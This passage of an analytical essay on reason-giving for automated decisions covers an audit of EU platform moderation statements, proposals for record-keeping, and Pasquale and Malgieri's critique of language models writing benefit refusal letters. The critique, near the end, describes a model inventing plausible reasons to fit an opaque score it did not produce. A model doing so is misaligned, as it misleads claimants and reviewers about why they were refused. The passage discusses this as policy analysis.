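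Online platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Brandes examined 25 statements in November 2026 and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. All 18 were filled in, but fifteen only repeated the ground or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not say what in the item had broken it.

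In the remaining seven statements, the platforms gave reasons the user could respond to. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", and another restricted an item because it contained pre-owned products. In the clearest statement, the platform said it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions the extension didn't use, and it named them. The developer could check whether the extension used them and appeal if it did.

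Some of the other entries would pass a software check for blank fields but don't properly explain the decision. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another listed five possible reasons and indicated that the applicable one was that the content wasn't in German, but recorded the content's language as German.

None of the 25 statements named a way to challenge the decision, but the database form has no field for this. Platforms must give that information to the user directly, and Brandes did not see the statements that users received. Those may also have explained the decisions better, so the study is evidence only about the public record.

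The count of 18 is uncertain for other reasons. Brandes put 396 platforms in random order and worked through them until there were 25 statements, skipping platforms that had none in the database on 2 November. With a few exceptions, Brandes took the first statement listed for each platform that day. A small marketplace therefore counted as much as a very large service. Even if every grade was correct, the sample is so small that the true share of platforms could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

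One language model graded the statements and another reviewed the grades, but Brandes, the study's only author, was the only person to check them. The result also depends heavily on which test is used. A stricter test, added after 13 statements had been read, required a statement to give a fact about the particular item, and only one passed. Brandes treats the result of the original, more lenient test as the main one. At least that result was not the one Brandes had predicted in the study plan, which was that most statements would explain why the rule applied.

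### Keeping records for a reviewer

Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a different approach in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). As Brandes describes it, they divide an automated decision process into commissioning, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. They then ask what an organisation should record at each stage so that someone can later review an individual decision or the whole process.

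The benefit office would record who decided to replace the rule about good cause with a score, and what alternatives they considered. It would keep the data and test results from building the model. For each decision, it would save the output, anything an official did with it, and what the office needs to run the case again. It would also record complaints and what it found when it investigated them. A reviewer could then discover that the office had never tested the score on people affected by a strike, a fact unlikely to appear in any letter to the claimant.

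These records can support both an explanation and a justification, but they are mainly for auditors and courts. The claimant still needs a letter she can use to decide whether a review is worth requesting. Cobbe, Lee and Singh also leave the format of the records to later guidance, so an office could keep many records without recording why it applied a rule to a particular person.

Record-keeping can also change what people record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A log that the office cannot edit would help prevent this.

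### Letting a language model write the reasons

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, argue that an office that uses an opaque score and must give reasons should not be allowed to take the shortcut of having a language model write them. Their example is American disability insurance, which receives more than two million applications a year. Of about a million people who applied in one year, 36 per cent succeeded at first and 59 per cent eventually, so more than 200,000 probably had to wait for money they were due.

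The agency already has software that searches application forms for the names of certain grave diseases and speeds up those claims. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a system that scores everything in the medical file. An applicant might need 100 points and lose 50 because he can walk, but only 25 if he needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet. Anyone could follow that scoring. But a system trained on thousands of past claims might deduct 20 points in some cases and 30 in others, with further exceptions within each group, until nobody could explain why a claim had failed. Even then, a language model trained on past decisions could write a refusal that read as if an official had written it.

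Pasquale and Malgieri worry that the model would invent facts or reproduce bias. Their main objection, which would apply even if it did neither, is that the model would be writing reasons to fit a score that another system produced. They call such reasons "misleading post hoc constructs". They also think the AI Act's high-risk rules would cover the scoring system but not the model that explains its decisions, so the explanation the applicant reads would be less regulated than the scoring.

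According to Pasquale and Malgieri, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks courts could legitimately use AI-written opinions if experts couldn't distinguish them from those of human judges. The best version of this argument is that a claimant can test a reason whoever or whatever wrote it, just as she can test the reasons a judge gives for a decision made on a hunch.

This reply works if the office decides the case on the reasons in the letter and an official answers for them, but not if the office still decides by the score. Suppose the model writes that two days was enough time to find other transport, and the claimant proves that there was none. Her score is still 36. The office can keep her payment stopped without a reason, or it can ask the model for another, which it will almost certainly produce. Any of these letters would also fail the GDPR's test if the office presented it as an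 account of how the software had decided, because it would not describe the principles "actually applied".

Pasquale and Malgieri would let opaque software grant urgent benefits without written reasons, but would never let it refuse a claim that meets a low threshold of plausibility. In an earlier draft, they proposed regular audits, a general statement of how the system works, and a human decision for anyone who challenges the result. Treating grants differently from refusals is sensible, since people seldom need reasons to contest a decision to pay them. But the software might pay someone whose job makes him ineligible, and people with unusual illnesses might wait longer because their files don't resemble earlier successful claims. Those left waiting would have no refusal to challenge, so the audits would have to look for delays as well as mistaken payments.
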